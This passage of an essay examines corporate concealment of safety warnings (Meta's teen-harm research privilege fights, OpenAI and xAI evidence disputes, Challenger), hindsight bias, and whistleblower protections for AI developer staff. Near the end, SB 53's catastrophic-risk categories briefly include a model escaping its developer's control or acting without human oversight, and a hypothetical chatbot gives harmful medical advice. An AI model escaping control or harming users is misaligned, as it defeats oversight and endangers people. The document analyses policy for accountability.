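In two of the exchanges, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators might use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into mental health harms. The fourth concerned a presentation researchers planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

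The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, gave Meta seven days to produce the documents. Judge Yvonne Williams applied the crime-fraud exception because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", though she noted in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

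Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) quotes her as saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. Within days, two courts in California had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). In July the District's appeals court let Williams's order stand, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Meta had asked it to step in before trial, which required a "clear and indisputable" error, so the refusal does not mean the appeals court agreed with her.

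| Court | Date | Did the exception apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court | 23 October 2025 | Yes | Probable cause that Meta used legal advice to obscure its liability |
| Federal court, Northern California | 12 January 2026 | No | The versions from before and after the advice both survived |
| State court, Los Angeles | 15 January 2026 | No | No showing that anyone had destroyed or concealed evidence |
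| D.C. Court of Appeals | 16 July 2026 | Left the first ruling in place | No clear and indisputable error |

The federal judge in California had sworn statements from Meta's employees that Williams had declined to consider. But the courts also disagreed about what counts as misconduct. Williams thought it could be misconduct for lawyers to have researchers soften their work while lawsuits were pending. The Los Angeles judge held that lawyers may advise on the direction and wording of research, and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

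The California rule is clearer, but it would not always preserve the evidence needed to prove an override. Suppose a lawyer persuades a researcher to cut the most worrying slide from a presentation to executives. Both versions survive, so nobody has destroyed anything, and a plaintiff can obtain the original. But the executives saw only the softened version and can truthfully say that the warning never reached them. Comparing the drafts would show that someone removed the slide, but privilege could conceal who asked for the change and why.

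A similar dispute arose in the federal case that May. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, but let it withhold messages with the in-house lawyers who had urged changes to it. However, courts have refused to treat legal advice to destroy evidence as privileged, according to a June opinion in the same litigation quoted in Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026).

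In September a federal judge in California ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims for 300 documents. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", an abbreviation for attorney-client privilege used in privilege logs. The hats may have been a joke and don't prove abuse. The judge's order was also not a finding that Meta's claims were false.

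### OpenAI's Slack messages

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over books it downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and later deleted. On 1 October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed set of emails and Slack messages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she found most of them were not legal advice. They concerned the training of OpenAI's models, the deletion of the Library Genesis data and plans to acquire more books.

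The dispute was about copyright, but an AI developer's staff could discuss a dangerous test result in the same kind of channel. Adding a lawyer to the channel would not make the whole conversation privileged. In Meta's piracy case, the California court likewise rejected a privilege claim over an entry in which an employee changed a status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", because what followed was ordinary business.

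The plaintiffs also wanted OpenAI's communications with its lawyers about the deletion, but Wang had not yet ruled on this. OpenAI had said in the litigation that it deleted the data because of "non-use". The plaintiffs argued that by giving one reason it had waived privilege over the others, since a client cannot disclose the helpful part of its legal advice and withhold the rest. OpenAI withdrew the wording and said it had never meant to reveal a privileged reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025). The plaintiffs also invoked the crime-fraud exception, which one lawyer described to Bloomberg Law as the "nuclear option".

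Later that month Williams rejected the argument that Meta had waived attorney-client privilege. An executive had publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research, but he had not disclosed any legal advice. A company can therefore publicly contradict its lawyers' advice without automatically losing the right to keep that advice secret.

### The case for private advice

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, argue that Williams's approach would threaten ordinary legal work. Lawyers routinely stop employees from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion, or from writing "this is negligence" when they mean that something went wrong. Companies facing complicated laws also need to ask whether a plan is legal without worrying that an opponent will read the question. If alleging fraud were enough to defeat privilege, plaintiffs could use the threat of disclosure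 to extract settlements.

Much of this is persuasive. A lawyer who stops a researcher from overstating the results of a small study has improved the report. Confidentiality can also improve safety. An engineer who thinks a product is illegal may speak more freely to a lawyer than in a group chat, and the lawyer may persuade executives to stop. The public would probably never learn of that warning, so privilege can also hide evidence that a company listened to its staff.

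The argument is much weaker when a lawyer removes a sound finding because a regulator might read it. This may help the company in court, but it also makes it harder for executives to learn of the danger. Courts can protect candid advice and still require companies to disclose test results, every draft of a report, and the names of everyone who received each draft. They would have to enforce this strictly, because the cigarette companies withheld thousands of scientific documents under rules that already excluded scientific facts from privilege.

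### Deleted and self-deleting messages

Companies may generally delete old messages to save money, protect privacy or reduce the damage from a hack. But once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, they have to preserve anything relevant to it. Their lawyers then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion. If a company uses messaging apps that erase conversations automatically, evidence disappears unless someone changes the settings.

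In February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly obstructing competition. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026), OpenAI alleged that xAI had directed employees to use self-deleting messages for every part of its business, even when it knew that it was planning to sue. The timing matters because a company planning a lawsuit can hardly claim that it did not expect one. But OpenAI, as the defendant, had an obvious interest in discrediting xAI, and its filing is an accusation, not a court's finding.

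That July, The New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to penalise OpenAI for deleting logs of ChatGPT conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also alleged OpenAI had concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. This, too, is one side's account. The logs record what customers and the chatbot wrote, so losing them would not by itself erase an employee's warning. Hiding a search tool could matter more in a safety case, as the long fight over the cigarette companies' indexes suggests.

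### Fewer readers and fewer notes

Meta restricted access to its research after Haugen's disclosures. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former researchers on its virtual reality products, testified to a Senate subcommittee that the company had also tightened lawyers' control over research into children's safety. Sattizahn described a study in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that a manager had ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes of the teenager's claims.

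Meta rejected the researchers' account as a false narrative built from a few examples. It said privacy law required it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Privacy law could plausibly explain deleting the recording, but it does not explain why researchers could not keep an anonymous note of the danger. The number of approved studies does not show how many proposals lawyers turned down or rewrote.

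Restricting access to records makes leaks less likely, but a court can still order the company to produce them. The company avoids both risks if employees never make the records. In the mid-1960s, Jim Fredrickson, a Reynolds scientist studying cancer-causing chemicals in smoke, was told to keep his results in laboratory notebooks and not to write a final report. The handwritten note from Thomas Osdene's files at Philip Morris, which began with an instruction to send documents to Cologne, also allowed contact by telephone and telex, adding that "these will be destroyed". Important letters were to go to a home address, where the note's writer would act on them and destroy them.

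Companies today can get similar advice without any suggestion of fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice cite a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, and another that recommends telling staff to stop writing memos about a dispute. An employee who follows such advice may still warn a manager in person. If the product later hurts someone, the employee and the manager may honestly remember the conversation differently.

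### What courts can do about missing evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. A judge first asks whether the company had a duty to keep the records, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the information is available elsewhere. A message that one employee deleted may survive on a colleague's phone. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting jurors hear about the deletion.

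A judge can impose the harshest penalties only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge can then tell jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company. xAI brought its own lawsuit, so such a finding could lead the judge to dismiss it.

Judges also have broad powers over companies that defy a direct order, and Fitzpatrick and Judge Gladys Kessler both used them against the cigarette makers. In Minnesota, Fitzpatrick also treated the release of documents as a penalty for the companies' repeated improper privilege claims.

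These penalties can decide a lawsuit without establishing what happened inside the company. Jurors may presume that a deleted conversation was damaging and still not know who gave a warning, who received it or what they decided. Judges usually cannot punish a company for failing to write something down. When a warning was only spoken, lawyers have to question the people involved separately under oath and compare their answers with calendars, travel records and whatever those people wrote to others afterwards.

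## What internal documents can and cannot prove

A leaked or court-ordered file may be used to support three separate conclusions: that an employee warned the company, that an executive overrode the warning, and that going ahead was reckless. Good evidence for one may do little to support the others. Readers usually know already that the product hurt people, and that knowledge can make one alarming email seem to prove all three.

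### Warnings, overrides and unreasonable decisions

One authentic, dated document can prove that a warning existed, as long as its author named a specific harm. Proving that someone overrode the warning also requires evidence of what the decision-maker knew and did, usually a reply, meeting minutes or testimony.

Whether the decision was unreasonable depends on how likely the harm seemed at the time, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes a formula from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand that US courts often cite. If *P* is the probability of an injury, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of preventing it, a defendant who took no precaution may be liable when *B* is less than *P* × *L*. For example, spending $100,000 to prevent a $1 million loss is worthwhile if the loss is more than 10% likely. The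 court is supposed to use the probability as it should have appeared before the accident.

Overriding a warning can be reasonable. Most customers would agree with an executive who released an app despite an unresolved warning that it would occasionally drain a phone's battery. People can also act unreasonably without overriding anyone, as when a Boeing engineer, answering a question, wrongly told a colleague that MCAS would shut down after a sensor fault. The engineer could have checked.

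| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A warning existed | An authentic, dated statement that names a harm | A general complaint about the company |
| Someone overrode it | Proof that a person able to stop the product knew of the unresolved concern and went ahead | A warning with no known recipient |
| The decision was unreasonable | The likelihood and size of the harm, as they appeared at the time, and the cost of preventing it | The fact that the harm later happened |

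### Experiments on hindsight

People find it hard to judge an old decision as though they did not know how it turned out. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes, usually a false one, as what had really happened.

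Students who did not know the result gave Britain, on average, a 34% chance of winning. Those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students who had read about the reported outcome rated it likelier than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important to students, who rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among students who believed Britain had won, and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. A lawyer or journalist who searches company email after an accident is likely to have the same trouble, because messages that fit the accident will stand out.

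In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome an average of 9.2 points higher. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, which is close to what readers do when they judge an executive. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

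Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful 2021 repeat of the second experiment with 890 people, which found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The size of the bias in short historical puzzles is therefore uncertain, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and legal judgment.

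Kamin and Rachlinski's own experiment is more relevant to company documents, because it included an internal warning. They played a recorded hearing, with slides, to 76 Stanford undergraduates. The hearing was about a city deciding whether to employ an operator for its drawbridge in winter, when no boats used the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the water. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth employing if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

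Every participant received a memo in which the city's disaster commission explained that ice or debris caught under the bridge could cause a flood and recommended that the city consider hiring a winter operator. One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. Two groups heard it as jurors, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In one of the jury groups, the judge warned participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

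| Group | Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning committee | Should the city hire an operator? | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jury | Was the city responsible for the flood damage? | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jury with a warning about hindsight | Was the city responsible for the flood damage? | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most jurors condemned a choice that three-quarters of the committee members had made on the same evidence, and the judge's warning made no measurable difference. The study was small, the participants did not deliberate as a jury would, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. The gap also does not prove that the jurors, rather than the committee, were wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. The testimony here seems to support the committee's choice, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only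 five of the previous 60 years, and a flood also required something to block the bridge.

An accident can still be legitimate evidence about the decision that preceded it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider this systematically. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, points out that courts often have imperfect information about how careful a defendant was, and can use the accident to help estimate the probability of negligence. For example, in the incomplete version of the invented email launch, the engineer's report on the filter is missing. If strangers stole users' bank statements the week after the launch, the filter had probably tested badly, and the head of product had probably read about the bad result. The theft makes an override more likely, but it would not show how dangerous the launch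 should have seemed if the filter had tested well.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold could stop the rings from sealing. Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Its managers withdrew that advice during a teleconference, although their engineers still objected.

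Many people remember the Challenger disaster as the clearest case of managers silencing a warning, with good reason. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that NASA had rejected its engineers' judgment that the booster joint's design was unacceptable, and had played down the problem as it grew worse.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from a similar view and planned to use Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct. After years studying an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct". *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains why. Several of the records that looked most damning meant something different inside NASA.

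- The Commission cited a 1977 memo in which Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, supposedly called the joint's design unacceptable. Ray had written that making "no change" was unacceptable and had listed possible changes. He later joined the team that carried them out.
- In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned of "catastrophe" if the joint failed. NASA used that word as a formal category for the consequences of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same rating as the boosters.
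- The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" in the boosters' safety charts. Vaughan found it in the charts for other parts too, because NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks left after all precautions were acceptable.
- A NASA manager had repeatedly waived a restriction on launching with the damaged joints. Commission members took this to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

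Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had together gradually come to accept the damage. When a shuttle returned with eroded O-rings, they analysed the erosion, judged it tolerable and flew again, and each safe return became a reason to tolerate the next case. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier assessments. Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission partly supports her, since he described test results that had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

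If Vaughan is right, a researcher who collected only the most frightening sentences from NASA's files would badly misread them. People there who wanted to convey alarm tended to use euphemisms, such as saying a choice would lead to "a bad day". A search for "catastrophe" would have found hundreds of routine forms and missed those remarks.

Some of her corrections matter more than others. If Ray thought leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable, he evidently thought the existing design was not good enough. The fuller memo matters mainly because it shows that NASA acted on his proposals, which weakens the claim that managers simply ignored him.

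Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but objects that she too often treats following the rules as proof of good faith, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Managers can follow every rule and still be using the rules to avoid a problem. Meiksins adds that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where managers excluded the engineers from the final decision. Thiokol's advice against launching was extremely unusual, and its engineers gave it without conclusive data. They may have been more worried in earlier years than NASA's files suggest.

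The decision on the evening before the launch is also harder to explain as a gradual mistake. Boisjoly's reasons for accepting earlier flights applied to conditions the engineers had data for, and the forecast was far colder. According to the Online Ethics Center, the engineers persuaded an official to oppose the launch, but he changed his mind under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, testified that he discussed Thiokol's concerns with the centre's director but decided not to pass them on to the managers of the wider shuttle programme. The Commission found that the people who approved the launch did not know that the engineers still opposed it.

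The officials with final authority did not override the engineers' warning, because it never reached them. Thiokol's managers, however, knew that their engineers still objected, and could probably have stopped the launch by standing by their original advice. Arguing that the engineers' data were too weak would be a poor defense, because weak data about a danger give little reason to think it absent. Their reversal looks like an override even if everyone followed NASA's rules, since the definition does not require rule-breaking or bad faith.

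According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Managers who should have known but did not were not overriding anything. Vaughan's account of how a whole organisation stopped seeing the danger helps explain how they could have missed it.

### How much a warning should count

Suppose that 5% of a company's launches cause serious harm. Employees object in writing before 90% of the harmful launches and 50% of the harmless ones. They warn of the exact failure that causes the harm before 60% of the harmful launches. They also warn just as exactly before 3% of the harmless launches, but of a failure that never happens. These invented figures give the following results for 2,000 launches.

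| Warning before launch | Among 100 harmful launches | Among 1,900 harmless launches | Chance of harm after such a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any written objection | 90 | 950 | 90 of 1,040, or about 9% |
| Exact failure named | 60 | 57 | 60 of 117, or about 51% |

Knowing that an employee objected to a launch, for any reason, raises the estimated chance of harm from 5% to only about 9%. Objections come before nine out of ten disasters, but employees also object to many harmless launches. Exact warnings come before fewer of the disasters, but they are 20 times as common before a harmful launch as before a harmless one, compared with 1.8 times for objections in general.

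A furious email is useful evidence only if employees write such emails much more often before harmful launches than before harmless ones. Some people are furious about every deadline, and others describe a deadly fault politely. By contrast, an employee who specifies which component will fail, how, and under what conditions has usually seen or tested something. A detailed prediction is also less likely than a vague one to come true by luck, because it can be wrong in far more ways.

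These probabilities also affect whether it was reasonable to go ahead. Under Hand's formula, assuming a delay would prevent the harm, a 9% chance justifies the delay if the harm would cost more than about 12 times as much as the delay. At 51%, the harm need only cost about twice as much. For a product that could kill hundreds of people, even a vague objection may justify waiting. But harm followed the exact warning only about half the time, so if the possible harm was small, an executive who heard such a warning and launched may have been unlucky rather than obviously foolish.

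In this example, only 10 of the 960 launches without an objection cause harm, so the lack of an objection is reassuring. It would be much less reassuring at a company whose lawyers had taught employees not to write down their concerns.

### Who chose the documents

The calculation works only because it includes the harmless launches. The public seldom sees the files on those launches, because lawyers sue and legislators investigate after something has gone wrong. If outsiders obtained the records of only the 100 harmful launches, they would correctly report that employees had objected to 90 of them. They would not learn of the 950 objections to launches that turned out to be harmless, or of the 57 exact warnings that proved wrong. An employee whose warning proved wrong has little reason to leak it, and no plaintiff needs it.

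People then select again when documents are released and quoted. Frances Haugen chose which pages to photograph and journalists chose which to quote, and Facebook complained of selective quotation. Lawyers pick exhibits that help their clients. The company may publish its more flattering research or claim privilege over other documents. It may also not want to release records that reflect well on it, such as a warning that led it to cancel a product, because they reveal that the product was dangerous.

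Investigators also choose among witnesses. Government investigators conducted 160 interviews about Challenger, but nearly 60% of those interviewed never testified to the Commission. Vaughan said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that the hearings had included too few working engineers, and that the Commission had mostly ignored Ray, the person at NASA who knew most about the joints.

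If a leaker publishes one authentic email containing a warning and hides a thousand others, the email's author still gave that warning. But the hidden messages may include an answer to it, so a selective leak can easily create the false impression that the company overrode the warning.

Drug approvals are a rare case where outsiders can see dissent over products that turned out well. US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish its internal scientific reviews 30 days after it approves a new drug. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined all 174 approvals of new drugs from 2011 to 2015 and found a recorded disagreement among reviewers or agency leaders in 42 of them, or 24%. In 12 cases, someone disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

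Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, followed the same drugs after approval. The FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning to the label, on 38% of the drugs with a recorded disagreement between reviewers and 62% of the others. The researchers suggest the rate was lower because the disagreements had led to precautions. Drugs that reviewers had disagreed about more often carried the FDA's most serious type of warning from the start, and 11 of the 12 whose approval was in dispute came with extra studies or a plan to manage the risks.

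This shows how misleading a collection of dissents from failed products could be. A journalist with the files of only the drugs that later caused trouble would find dissent in some of them, and could easily assume it had predicted the trouble. But the finding does not mean that an objection makes a product safer, or that companies can ignore one. Many of the disagreements concerned lesser matters, including label wording, and a drug that already has a severe warning may need fewer new ones. The sample also leaves out any drug that the FDA rejected because a reviewer objected.

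### Checking a released document

The most useful check is to read the full thread. Ray's memo seemed much more damning in summary than it did with his list of proposed changes, and jurors who heard the context of Mark Forkner's apparent confession acquitted him. Reading the messages in date order and stopping at the day of the decision also helps keep later events from influencing which messages seem important. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might.

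The next step is to look for the reply. Whether the warning was overridden depends on whether the recipient gave a good answer, promised to fix the fault or said to launch anyway. If no reply has survived, that does not prove a refusal, because the recipient may have replied by telephone or never opened the message.

To judge how much a warning should have worried people, an investigator needs to know about the company's other launches and the objections to them. A court or regulator could ask for the safety team's objections to products that proved harmless or were postponed, as well as to those that caused harm. Someone who did not know which products had failed could then grade how specific each warning was, because people who know about an accident may read a vague remark as an exact prediction of it.

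Testimony under oath can fill gaps in the documents. The official paperwork certifying that Challenger was ready to fly did not mention the O-ring problem. The Commission learned of the teleconference from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had taken part in it, and questioning revealed that Reinartz had decided not to refer the concerns to the wider programme's managers. But sworn testimony can also be wrong. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, testified that everyone had known about the O-ring concerns and that the records of the flight reviews would confirm it. The Commission checked the records for Challenger's flight and found no mention of the concerns.

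## Disclosure from inside AI developers

Outsiders can't read a warning in context, or check whether anyone replied, until someone releases the messages. An AI developer's employees can release them earliest, sometimes before any harm has occurred. Frances Haugen had to base her complaints on the claim that investors were misled, because no federal law protected people who reported a danger that broke no law. California has since passed a law that protects AI developers' staff who report dangers, but it covers few dangers short of a catastrophe.

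### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn more than developers choose to publish.

Employees' protection for reporting a concern depends on whether the company has broken the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that any employee who tells the authorities about a legal violation, including a breach of SB 53 itself, is protected. The act prohibits the largest developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks or departing from their published safety frameworks.

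When an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects them only if they are a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by losing control of a model. LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of the bill covered more people.

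The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model would have to do one of three things:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
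- escape the control of its developer or user.

Under the text of the law reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and show the reports and responses every quarter to officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. These rules could produce the evidence that was missing at Boeing, where no procedure brought safety problems to the board. A report through the channel would be a dated warning, and the quarterly papers would show which directors had received it.

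An employee needs only "good faith" to submit a report through the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere worry but little evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law if the company fired them.

An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This standard favours employees, but the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. Damages from the employee's lawsuit would be a more serious deterrent.

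### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a section protecting employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has no such section and does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, will let any member of the public report a critical safety incident but does not require the state to review the report. The reports that developers file are exempt from the state's public records law.

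New York's general whistleblower law is more useful. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that employees could sue under this law after raising concerns about AI. LawAI notes that the law covers significant harm to even one person and protects contractors.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting these breaches (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act within a set time or the public faces imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives who could face retaliation at work. LawAI considers the lack of protection for relatives a serious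 omission from SB 53, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

US securities law offers whistleblowers money as well as protection. Debevoise explains that the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. But the SEC paid only $60 million in awards in its 2025 fiscal year, far less than in earlier years, and has given less priority to enforcing Rule 21F-17, which bans confidentiality agreements that stop people from contacting the agency. The complaint also has to be about a securities violation.

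The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would go much further. It would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The quoted wording is close to a definition of an overridden safety warning. A whistleblower who won a case would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

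The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to *S. 1792* on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, were still urging Congress to adopt it. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) could weaken existing protection. It would override state AI laws for three years, possibly including SB 53's rules on retaliation, depending on the final wording.

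### A lawful but dangerous launch

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco finds that a new chatbot sometimes tells people with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine. She warns the head of product, who launches the chatbot without fixing it. The launch breaks no law. If she is right, the chatbot could kill dozens of people over a year, in separate incidents.

| Law | Status | Protection for reporting this danger | Who could receive the report |
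|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No: separate deaths, and not a listed type of risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | No: nothing on retaliation | The state, but only about incidents |
| New York's general law | In force | Probably, if she worked in New York | Managers and public bodies |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Only if the launch breached EU law | The company, authorities, sometimes the public |
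| US securities law | In force | Only if the company had misled investors or broken another securities rule | SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Yes | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

In California, her best option would be to find a law she reasonably believed the company had broken, since the state protects such reports even if the employee is mistaken. A lawyer might look for a misleading public statement about the chatbot's safety. But a researcher who reports a medical danger should be protected without needing a lawyer to reframe it as an advertising complaint.

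Her position would be stronger if she had found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. As a member of a safety team, she would probably be a covered employee and could report the danger itself. A colleague in marketing could not report the danger, but could report that the company had violated SB 53 by ignoring its own published framework.

Even then, her report might achieve little. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to publish her report, so she could keep her job while the public learned nothing about the launch.

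### Contracts and shares

Confidentiality agreements can silence people on matters that no whistleblower law covers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues also cite a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

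A month later, insiders alleged that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer notes that reports under the policy go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against any accusations in them.

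Shares put pressure on current employees too, because OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and someone who leaves early may lose valuable future payouts. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, and a court can award damages for retaliation. Neither protection helps an employee whose serious concern falls outside the law's narrow categories.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta then enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it. According to Transformer, when she appeared on stage in London months later, she pointedly stayed silent whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

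### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

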